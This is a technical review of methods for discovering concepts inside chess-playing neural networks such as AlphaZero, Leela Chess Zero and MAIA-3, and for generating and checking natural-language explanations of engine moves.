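In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the concepts behind AlphaZero's chess plans. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning it is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Like a linear probe, their method represents a concept as a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in a layer's activations, but it needs no labels to find new concepts.

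The method starts with positions that are likely to involve advanced knowledge. These are positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of its network, 75 rating points apart, choose different moves. The preprint says the stronger version would score an average of 0.68 points per game against the weaker one, but the standard Elo formula gives about 0.61.

AlphaZero's tree search then supplies pairs of lines to compare. The preferred line is the continuation the search chooses, and the inferior line is another path through the tree with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the preference. The preferred line may increase the concept, for example by making the pieces more active, or avoid increasing it, for example by not losing a piece. If two lines have similar values and visit counts, the choice between them may be arbitrary,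 so the researchers can leave that pair out.

The optimisation problem is simplest for a static concept with labelled positions. If $\mathbf{z}^+$ stands for the activations of a position with the concept and $\mathbf{z}^-$ for those of a position without it, the problem is

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^- \;\text{ for every pair}$$

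Here $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of $\mathbf{v}$, ignoring their signs. Minimising it favours a sparse vector, as the similar penalty did for AlphaZero's probes. For a dynamic concept, the comparison runs along the lines of play:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

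The index $t$ counts positions along a line of length $T$, and $j$ marks where an inferior line branches off. Schut and colleagues set $\tilde{T} = T - 5$, so that even the last branch runs for several moves. They reverse the inequality for a concept that the preferred line avoids. If a concept concerns only one player, they compare every second position.

As printed, both problems have a vector of zeros as a useless solution, since it satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. Requiring the preferred line to score higher by some margin rules this out, so the following example adds a margin of 1.

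### An example with two activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the preferred line and one inferior line produce these numbers:

| Position | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 1$ | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| $t = 2$ | (4, 3) | (2, 4) | (2, −1) |

The constraints are $2v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$ and $2v_1 - v_2 \ge 1$. Adding them gives $4v_1 \ge 2$, so $v_1$ must be at least 0.5, and the solution is $\mathbf{v} = (0.5, 0)$. The first activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps. The second is higher at one step and lower at the other, so its coefficient is zero.

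Now suppose the search tree contains another inferior line, branching off after the first position, with activations (5, 1) at $t = 2$. The difference from the preferred line is (−1, 2), which adds the constraint $-v_1 + 2v_2 \ge 1$. The old vector fails because it gives the new line 2.5 and the preferred line only 2. Summing the new constraint and $2v_1 - v_2 \ge 1$ gives $v_1 + v_2 \ge 2$, and the best solution is now $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)$. One more line changes the supposed concept from a single activation to a combination of two. Schut and colleagues use several inferior lines to make it less likely that a vector reflects noise or mixes several concepts.

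This protection is limited in a real network. The layer they studied most has 16,384 activations, and one position typically gives far fewer constraints. If the differences between the lines are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some vector will satisfy all the constraints, whether or not the network represents a matching concept. Finding a vector is therefore weak evidence until it also works on other positions.

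The vectors for labelled concepts generalised to new positions. Schut and colleagues fitted them to 80% of the data and checked how often the constraints held in the rest. In layer 19, the last layer before the network divides into its two heads, the constraints held in 99% of cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a set of strategic puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's evaluation terms. A random direction would satisfy the constraints in about half of cases. In two layers of the value head, the figures for Stockfish's terms were 75% and 73%. The value head evidently retains some of this information, though the test doesn't show whether its output depends on that information.

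### Choosing layers that may hold something new

To decide where to look for new concepts, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They ran AlphaZero's network on both sets and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span.

| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
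| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (shared by both heads) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span more directions in layers 19 and 23, even though their inputs span slightly fewer, so the researchers searched these two layers. Rank is only a rough guide to the number of concepts, because it includes directions along which the positions barely vary, and a direction may not mean anything.

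When explaining values, the choice of layers matters more than the ranks. The value head takes its input from layer 19, so a concept found there can influence the value estimate. Layer 23 is part of the policy head, so a concept found there can affect the network's choice of move but not its value estimate.

### Keeping concepts that a student can learn

Many of the vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes two filters that remove them.

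The researchers first collect prototypes, which are positions that exemplify the concept. They run the search on many positions and keep those in which $\mathbf{v}$ scores the preferred line at least as high as an inferior line at every step. For a labelled static concept, they instead take the 2.5% of positions with the highest scores. They then randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

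The student is an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero, the latest one that chooses the same best move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. It trains on the other prototypes by minimising

$$\sum_{x} \text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x), \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\right)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the set of move probabilities in position $x$ and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the student then agrees with the teacher more often on the test prototypes, the concept counts as teachable. For comparison, another student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

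In the published examples, students learned faster from a concept's prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small training set, they reached a level of agreement that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training.

Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. This weakens the conclusion that the students learned a particular concept, because the prototypes may simply be more instructive, whatever they have in common. Training a student on one concept and testing it on another would help separate the two explanations. Because the students imitate only move probabilities, the filter can also keep a concept that has no effect on the value.

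This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the reduction to the 20% threshold for choosing a student, so the figure doesn't measure how many candidates had a suitable student that then failed to learn.

### Comparing the survivors with human games

The novelty filter tests whether AlphaZero's games describe a concept vector better than human games do. It takes the main directions of variation in each set of activations, $\mathbf{u}^a_i$ for AlphaZero and $\mathbf{u}^h_i$ for humans, and tries to rebuild $\mathbf{v}$ from the first $k$ of each:

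$$\min_{\beta}\left\lVert\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^h_i\right\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\left\lVert\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^a_i\right\rVert^2$$

The score is positive if the human directions reconstruct $\mathbf{v}$ with a larger error than AlphaZero's directions do. Suppose $\mathbf{v} = (3, 4)$ and $k = 1$. If the main human direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0.6, 0.8), it reproduces $\mathbf{v}$ exactly, and the score is 16. Schut and colleagues keep a concept only if its score is positive for every $k$ they try.

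This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The score measures novelty relative to a sample of games. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely reach positions that call for it. The candidates also come from AlphaZero's games, which may give AlphaZero's directions an advantage in reconstructing them. Still, with the filter, people don't have to judge whether an idea is new before anyone has described it.

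### A concept without a name

Each surviving concept consists of a vector and a set of prototypes. In two prototypes of one concept, White makes a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. In the first, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead plays it to g5, then retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, and in one continuation this allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. In the second prototype, White moves the queen to d2 and later offers the pawn in front of its own king.

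Schut and colleagues suggest that the examples share the idea of using tactical weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. Their description could fit many strong moves, so it would hardly help someone recognise another example. They point out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words already have established meanings.

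They also drew a graph linking each new concept with labelled ones, weighting each link by how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together. For the quiet moves, the strongest links were with White's space and with recapturing. Another concept was negatively linked to king safety, and in its prototypes AlphaZero left its king less protected than usual. Such links give a reader some idea of what a concept is about but don't define it.

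The researchers therefore presented the concepts as unlabelled puzzles, and four grandmasters matched AlphaZero's moves more often after studying them. A person may be able to learn a concept from examples without being able to name it. Explaining a value this way is harder, since "the value is high because of whatever these four positions share" leaves the listener to work out what the positions share.

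These concepts are linked only indirectly to the value estimate. Value estimates help determine which line the search selects, but Schut and colleagues do not measure how a discovered vector affects the value head. In the preprint, they did shift activations along vectors for labelled strategic themes, and AlphaZero's network then solved more puzzles on those themes. That experiment measured the network's preferred move, not its value estimate.

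### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Schut and colleagues solve a separate optimisation problem for each concept. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features at once. It addresses a difficulty known as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons and a single neuron therefore responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a combination of a few features from a large set:

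$$\mathbf{a} = \text{ReLU}(W_E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_D\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

The entries of $\mathbf{a}$ say how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. In the usual version, training minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1$$

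The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

A transcoder has almost the same form as an autoencoder, but it takes the input $\mathbf{x}$ of one part of the network and predicts that part's output $\mathbf{y}$, so its error is $\lVert\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2$. Its features describe steps in the computation, whereas an autoencoder's features describe what is present in the activations. Some transcoders keep only the $K$ largest feature activations instead of using a sparsity penalty. If five features have activations of 0.1, 2.3, 0.4, 1.7 and 0.6 and $K = 2$, the transcoder keeps 2.3 and 1.7 and sets the rest to zero.

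Neither objective includes the value or the choice of move. Both favor features that improve the reconstruction, so a feature's importance to an output needs a separate test.

### Features in Leela Chess Zero

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied these tools to BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project. BT4 is a transformer with 15 layers that represents the board as 64 squares. In each layer, an attention module moves information between squares, and a second module, the MLP, then processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP and a related model, called Lorsa, for every attention module. A Lorsa feature's activation on square $i$ is

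$$a_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that square $i$ gives to square $j$, and $\mathbf{w}$ picks out the information that passes between them. The individual terms show where the information came from. Each model has 16,384 features, of which at most 30 are active on a square.

The replacements explain at least 60% of the variance in each original module's output, but not much more than that for some attention modules in the middle layers. The analysis leaves out any feature that the reconstruction misses.

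To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, proposed a meaning, and tested that meaning with a rule. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is how often the feature is active on squares that fit the rule.

| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
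| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Predicted value above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Predicted value below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Three chess players also rated how consistent the features' activations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own MLP neurons.

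The two value features explain little. They are active on every square when the predicted value is very high or very low, so they only restate the network's prediction, as "higher Q-value" does. To explain the value, a researcher would have to find out which earlier features activate these two.

### Tracing a checkmate

Lin and colleagues did trace features to an output, but the output was the probability of a move. They remove a feature $f$ from the network's activations, run the later layers as usual, and measure the effect on move $m$:

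$$\text{Eff}(f, m) = P(m \mid f \text{ removed}) - P(m)$$

The researchers keep the features with the largest effects and test which earlier features change the activations of later ones. They call the resulting network of features a reasoning pathway.

In the main example, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move only a 28.8% probability and prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%. The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen. Three Lorsa features, in different layers, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking that transfer lowered the probability of the mating move to 23.35%. A stronger intervention, which pushed the activations against all three features, lowered it to 0.7%.

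Another feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. It is inactive on h7, since the rook doesn't defend that square. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%. This is good evidence that the network's choice depends on whether the rook defends h7.

Their explanation for why the network didn't give the mate a higher probability is less complete. Removing a feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%, almost the same as taking the pawn off the board. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes the queen seem protected, so the network is less likely to move it. But changing the feature they associate with the queen's protection raised the probability by only 3.62 percentage points, so most of the 62-point increase remains unexplained.

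These interventions show more about what the network uses than a probe does, but they concern move choice, not the value. One could define a feature's effect on the value in the same way, as $v$ with the feature removed minus $v$ without the change, but Lin and colleagues do not report that measurement. The features behind a move would be a poor substitute because they differ so much between moves in the same position. The sets of 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves had an average Jaccard similarity of only 7%.

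### Features tied to squares in a human-like network

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer design that also represents each square separately. They used it for both Leela Chess Zero and MAIA-3, which predicts human moves. They looked for features in an earlier version of MAIA-3, so the results describe a model of human play rather than an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

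Their cross-layer transcoder covers the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers. Features in the fourth layer can contribute to the reconstruction of both layers' outputs, so a pattern that persists needn't appear as two separate features. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\text{MSE}_j + \lambda\,\text{mean}\left[\tanh(c\,\pi_f a_f)\right]$$

The first term averages the reconstruction error over the $K = 2$ layers. In the second, $a_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, $\pi_f$ is the average size of its contribution per unit of activation, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore discourages using many features without forcing the important ones to be weak.

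With 8,192 features to examine, Monroe and colleagues annotated the first 20 from each layer. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample. Many of these features matched tactical ideas such as forks and pins and were most active on the squares involved. Some were hard to understand from the whole board but made sense once the researchers saw which square had activated them.

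This is useful for an explanation because "the knight on e5 is pinned" is easier to check than "the position contains a pin". But Monroe and colleagues give no precision or recall figures, and they do not test the features against the policy head or the value head.

### What each method needs and where it can fail

None of these methods needs a list of concepts, but each needs other material, and someone still has to interpret the results.

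| | Matrix factorisation | Schut's method | Autoencoders and transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers supply | Positions and a number of factors | Search trees, saved versions of the agent, human games | Very many positions, a number of features, a sparsity setting |
| Sequences of moves | Not covered | Covered | Not directly covered |
| Who names the result | Researchers, from maps | Researchers or players, from prototypes | Researchers, from squares with high activation |
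| Link with the value | None shown | Indirect, through the search | None measured on the value output |

Sparse autoencoders can be adapted for sequences. Lin and colleagues mention an earlier project that used them to compare good and bad lines of play in Leela Chess Zero. Researchers can also look for concepts in lines of play without using activations.

Readers can easily overlook failures when researchers present only the features they understood. Lin and colleagues say that some features remained uninterpretable, perhaps because the replacement models are inaccurate or because people can't recognise the pattern. They also found that language models could not interpret features reliably, even when given the board and the active squares. An explanation that left out every unnamed feature would appear to cover more of the value than it does, as would a weighted sum of concepts presented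 without its residual.

Splitting one concept across several features causes a different problem. The feature for a mate threat by the opponent's queen was active on only 10% of the squares that fitted its rule. Lin and colleagues suggest that low recall often occurs because the network makes finer distinctions than the rule, so that several features each cover part of what a player would call one concept. Removing one of these features might barely change the value, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that mate threats don't matter. The three bishop features show that a function can also be spread over several layers. Grouping related features before measuring their effect would help, but researchers would have to decide which ones belong together.

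Other features do little more than describe the input. An "opponent's knight" feature with perfect precision and recall is easy to name, but anyone can already see the knight on the board. Such features can strongly affect a decision, as the feature for the pawn on g2 does, but its name doesn't explain why an extra defender should make the network less likely to choose checkmate. Some of these features may arise without training, so comparisons with random networks are important.

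## Finding concepts in lines of play and writing the explanation

Explaining to a player why a network values one move above another takes more than finding concepts in its activations. Someone also has to work out which concepts separate the two moves and put them into words. State2Explanation's fixed sentences can't explain a quiet pawn move that prepares a capture, because the relevant concept appears only later in the line. Newer methods analyze the positions each move leads to, and most use a language model to write the explanation.

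### Comparing what happens after each move

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) presents the method BinProp, short for "binary properties". It needs positions, moves and an engine's evaluations, but no access to activations. A language model writes small Python functions, called motifs, that each return true or false for a board. BinProp explains a move with motifs that tend to be true after that move and false after the alternative.

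One of Press and Golubev's examples comes from a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand. Anand, playing Black, advanced a pawn to d4, while Stockfish preferred advancing another pawn to c4. Both are quiet pawn moves, so the positions right after them look much alike. BinProp plays out both moves and looks for properties that appear in only one continuation. They give passed pawns, restricted pieces and superior piece activity as typical differences.

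In the tests, Stockfish plays both sides for at least six plies (a ply is one player's move) after each of the two moves. It continues until it reaches a quiet position, where neither king is in check and no piece is about to be lost, then branches into several plausible continuations. Positions that keep the better move's advantage are used as positive examples, and positions that follow the weaker move are used as negatives.

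This lets BinProp explain the quiet pawn move to d5, because by the time it compares the positions, the rook is gone and "ahead in material" can be true. It also means the method explains Stockfish's value after search, since the motifs describe positions that only search would reach.

### Building and choosing motifs

BinProp first builds a set of general motifs, using 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones from strong players' online games. A winning position has an evaluation between +1.25 and +2.5 pawns for the side to move, and a losing position has one between −2.5 and −1.25. In each of 100 rounds, the language model proposes a motif $f$, and the program measures how much more often it holds in winning positions ($W$) than in losing ones ($L$):

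$$\Delta(f) = P(f \mid W) - P(f \mid L)$$

"The side to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so $\Delta$ is 56 percentage points. BinProp rejects any motif with a $\Delta$ of one point or less and shows the language model some losing positions where the motif held.

A second test removes duplicates by keeping only the motif with the larger $\Delta$ when an existing motif also holds in more than 70% of the winning positions where the new one holds. One candidate, about having extra pieces other than pawns, held in 10,870 winning positions, and the side to move was ahead in material in all of them. Its $\Delta$ was 9.7 points, so BinProp rejected it.

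Runs with eight language models produced 192 motifs. Most sets included a material advantage and the bishop pair. One less obvious motif detects when the opponent has more pieces tied to defense. Another, which hardly any player would use, counts material only on the central squares from c3 to f6.

To explain a move, BinProp checks every motif against the positives and negatives. A motif's fit is the share of positives where it is true or the share of negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks motifs by $\Delta$ multiplied by fit. Suppose the material motif has a $\Delta$ of 0.56 and is true in half of the positives and false in all the negatives. Its fit is 0.5, so it scores $0.56 \times 0.5 = 0.28$. A motif about weak squares with a $\Delta$ of 0.19 and a perfect fit scores 0.19, so it ranks below material even though it separates these two moves better.

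The ranking formula doesn't seem to help much. In tests with four of the language models, choosing at random among motifs with a fit of at least 50% did about as well. Checking the fit matters far more. When Press and Golubev skipped the check and chose by $\Delta$ alone, Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%.

A program then records the facts that made each chosen motif true and inserts them into sentence templates. In a 2022 game between Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, one motif compared the pressure on the two kings. White's bishop on d3 attacked g6 and h7, White's queen on a3 attacked f8, and g6 was undefended. Black had no such attacks near White's king. A language model rewrites the sentences to make them easier to read, and a script checks the stated squares, attacks, defenders and material against the board. If no rewrite passes, the reader gets the original sentences.

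### Testing whether a motif generalises

A motif can separate two small sets of positions without being informative. In one test position, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true in the positives and false in the negatives, but it had little to do with which side was better. It resembles "knight on a4", which Das and colleagues rejected as a concept.

Press and Golubev detect such motifs with a third set, the nearby negatives. To build one, they follow a good continuation, replace one of its later moves with a weaker one that loses the advantage, and add the opponent's best reply. The resulting line looks very similar to a positive but has a worse evaluation. The pawn was also on d6 in the nearby negatives, so the motif failed this test.

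For each of 100 positions from master games, the language model sees four positives and four negatives. The researchers then test its motifs on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight nearby negatives. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies:

$$\text{score} = \min(A_{\text{positive}},\, A_{\text{negative}},\, A_{\text{nearby}})$$

A motif that is right on every positive and negative but wrong on every nearby negative scores 0. One that is right on at least seven boards of each kind scores at least 0.875. A test position's score is usually the average over up to three motifs.

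The table compares direct prompting with BinProp. In direct prompting, the language model proposes motifs from the eight boards alone. Each cell lists the direct prompting score first.

| Language model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 → 0.296 | 0.159 → 0.314 | 0.355 → 0.241 | 0.269 → 0.327 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 → 0.291 | 0.190 → 0.301 | 0.425 → 0.483 | 0.300 → 0.327 |
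| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 → 0.254 | 0.181 → 0.303 | 0.371 → 0.497 | 0.297 → 0.313 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 → 0.233 | 0.141 → 0.299 | 0.359 → 0.506 | 0.231 → 0.336 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 → 0.216 | 0.141 → 0.274 | 0.415 → 0.528 | 0.253 → 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 → 0.214 | 0.051 → 0.149 | 0.130 → 0.352 | 0.086 → 0.293 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 → 0.205 | 0.245 → 0.300 | 0.393 → 0.502 | 0.275 → 0.329 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 → 0.174 | 0.109 → 0.264 | 0.378 → 0.401 | 0.204 → 0.233 |

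BinProp did better in 31 of the 32 comparisons, all except Fable 5 in draughts. In chess, the average gain was 15.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.5 to 17.9), though the interval for DeepSeek alone included zero.

Direct prompting often produced motifs tied to particular squares, such as White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5. This is perhaps because it had only eight boards to work from, while BinProp had tested its motifs on 200,000. It is less clear that the feedback between rounds helps. In shorter runs with a similar number of tokens, three of the four best chess models did better when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier results.

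The absolute scores are low. Every result in chess, Go and shogi is below the average score of about 0.35 that tossing a coin for each board would give. A sensible motif can do worse than a coin because it tends to give the same answer for similar boards, and the nearby negatives are chosen to be similar to the positives. A motif with a low score can therefore still be meaningful, but it often fails to track where the advantage went.

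The chess metric also penalises one kind of correct explanation. When Press and Golubev construct a nearby negative, they allow no capture or promotion in the last two plies, so it has the same material count as the good position it is paired with. If a move is better because it wins a pawn, the extra pawn will still be there after a later mistake has spoiled the position. "Ahead in material" would then score badly because it is true of both positions, even though it may be why the move was better.

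Two further tests suggest that the score measures something useful. Press and Golubev fitted a weighted sum of ten motifs to Stockfish's evaluations, much as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero's values. Sets of motifs with higher scores more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better of two continuations (correlation 0.66). Fifteen titled players compared explanations from BinProp and direct prompting without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance.

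In Go, the motifs include estimates of territory and comparisons of how many groups are close to capture. Press and Golubev also applied them to AlphaGo's surprising move 37 against Lee Sedol. They found three motifs that held eight plies after that move but not after any of three alternatives. This is only suggestive, because about two in every 35 random yes-or-no properties would show the same pattern on four boards.

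### Giving a language model concepts or moves

A more direct approach is to tell a language model which concepts are present and let it write the commentary. Jaechang Kim and colleagues did this in 2025 with concept-guided chess commentary (CCC). According to Press and Golubev, CCC ranks 21 concept probes on Leela Chess Zero's network and gives the top five to the language model. Unlike BinProp, CCC therefore uses concept vectors from inside a chess network.

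Press and Golubev tested CCC with Fable 5 by converting its commentary into motifs. CCC scored 0.051, direct prompting 0.031 and BinProp 0.296. For a knight move to e4 in a 1980 game between Anatoly Karpov and Evgeny Ermenkov, CCC mentioned the centralised knight, while BinProp combined the material balance, king safety and attacking pressure. The comparison favours BinProp because CCC was designed to comment on a move, while the metric tests properties of positions several moves later. Commentary that couldn't be successfully converted to code also scored zero.

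In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) argue that concepts such as "fork" are too abstract for a player to act on. They judge a description by how well somebody plays after reading it.

Their system starts with a small tree of engine lines. It contains the engine's best move at each of the player's turns and up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's turns. A language model turns the tree into a written plan. A second player, usually another language model, then uses the plan to solve a puzzle. At each of the opponent's turns, the test tries up to three replies and continues with the one that the player handles worst, so a plan that covers only the expected replies will do badly. The final score is the player's chance of winning, which Cui and colleagues calculate from Stockfish's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, $c$:

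$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn gives about 0.59. The table shows average scores on 100 puzzles for two OpenAI models as players. The model o3 wrote the texts.

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept names | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Text written from concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Text written from engine lines | 0.813 | 0.580 |
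| Engine lines as data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| (The engine itself plays) | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Engine lines helped the stronger player a great deal, but concept names alone did not help it. The weaker player gained from concept names, so calling them "too abstract" slightly overstates the problem. It gained more from o3's text about those concepts, partly because o3 added its own specific moves. Giving the writer concept names as well as engine lines slightly lowered both players' scores.

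Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on puzzles from a chess manual, where perfect play would score 0.722. The students averaged 0.437 without help, 0.531 with the manual's solutions and 0.513 with o3's text. When the opponent always played the engine's preferred reply, students scored higher with o3's text (0.604) than with the manual's solutions (0.573). The generated text apparently explained the main line well but helped less when the opponent deviated from it.

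The students never received bare concept names, so the evidence against bare names comes only from language models. Solving a puzzle is also a different task from understanding a value. "Black's king is exposed" may be the correct reason for a high value even if it doesn't help anyone find the next move.

### Connecting a language model to a chess network

CCC reduces what the chess network has computed to five concept names. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) skip this step in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* and connect a language model directly to a chess network's activations. Their system, Queen, joins a 15-layer Leela network to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model. Extra layers between the two let the language model draw on the activations for all 64 squares as it produces each word. Leela's layers feed the language model's layers in order, from early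 to late.

Training has three stages:

1. The connecting layers learn to answer questions about the board, first about where the pieces are and which moves are legal, then about positions several moves ahead. Leela and the language model themselves stay unchanged.
2. The system learns the format of an explanation from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for 15,000 positions.
3. Over seven rounds, the system explains the positions after its three most promising moves. Another language model merges these into one explanation of the original position, and the system trains on the results.

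The third stage resembles tree search, but it uses texts about later positions instead of values. The merged text can therefore explain why the other moves are worse.

In one example, Queen recommends that Black promote a pawn to a queen with check. White has to capture the new queen, and Black then takes a rook. The text gives this line, lists two other promising moves, and describes Black as winning by about 5.22 pawns because of the remaining endgame. This gives a player the number, the line behind it and a reason in words, which is close to what they would want to know about a value.

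Queen's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 2071. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale. Each rating comes from only 32 games. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, 68.8% of Queen's predicted lines contained no mistake, slightly more than Gemini's 66.9%. Queen's first move was sound in 91.6% of the puzzles.

Queen is much weaker at naming ideas, so a player could get an excellent move with a wrong explanation. The language model Sol judged whether each explanation used concepts such as forks and pins appropriately and without inventing any. On a scale from 1 to 5, Queen scored 2.76, behind Gemini (3.30) and Sol itself (3.61), though Sol's score is somewhat suspect because it judged its own explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues think that repeated merging may carry invented motifs from one round to the next, and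 that the system can't learn from this process to describe motifs it has never seen.

It is also unclear whose values the text explains. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that Queen doesn't simply copy Leela's choice and add a justification. But someone who wants to know why Leela prefers a move would get an explanation of Queen's preference instead.

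*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information is lost when a chess network's output reaches a language model as text. It compares two versions of a system called LLAMIA, both of which received a list of the engine's best moves with their probabilities and values. One version also received the engine's activations, converted into 32 artificial "words". That version did better on all six chess tasks in the study, including commentary, where the text-only version barely improved during training. So the activations seem to contain something useful for commentary that a list of moves and values leaves out. Neither LLAMIA nor Queen shows what that is, whereas a motif or a concept probe has a definition that people can inspect.

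### How often the text is wrong about the board

Fluent commentary can place a piece on the wrong square or describe an attack that doesn't exist. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their system, ACT-Eval, splits a text into claims and each claim into sub-claims. A language model then checks the sub-claims using chess software that can list attacks, play out moves and call an engine.

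For example, one claim was that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The queen did move to the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. Only one of the three sub-claims was right, so the whole claim counted as wrong.

Hebbar and colleagues tested commentary on 325 moves. Some language models could also use chess tools while writing, including Stockfish.

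| Language model | Wrong sub-claims, no tools | Wrong sub-claims, with tools | Fully correct claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 74.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 59.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 57.1% | 57.2% |

The two smaller models in the study, tested without tools, got 44% and 56% of their sub-claims wrong. Tools reduced the errors for all four larger models, but a low sub-claim error rate can be misleading. With tools, GPT-5.4 got about one sub-claim in eleven wrong, yet around 40% of its full claims contained an error. The remaining mistakes were mostly tactical, such as overlooking a defence.

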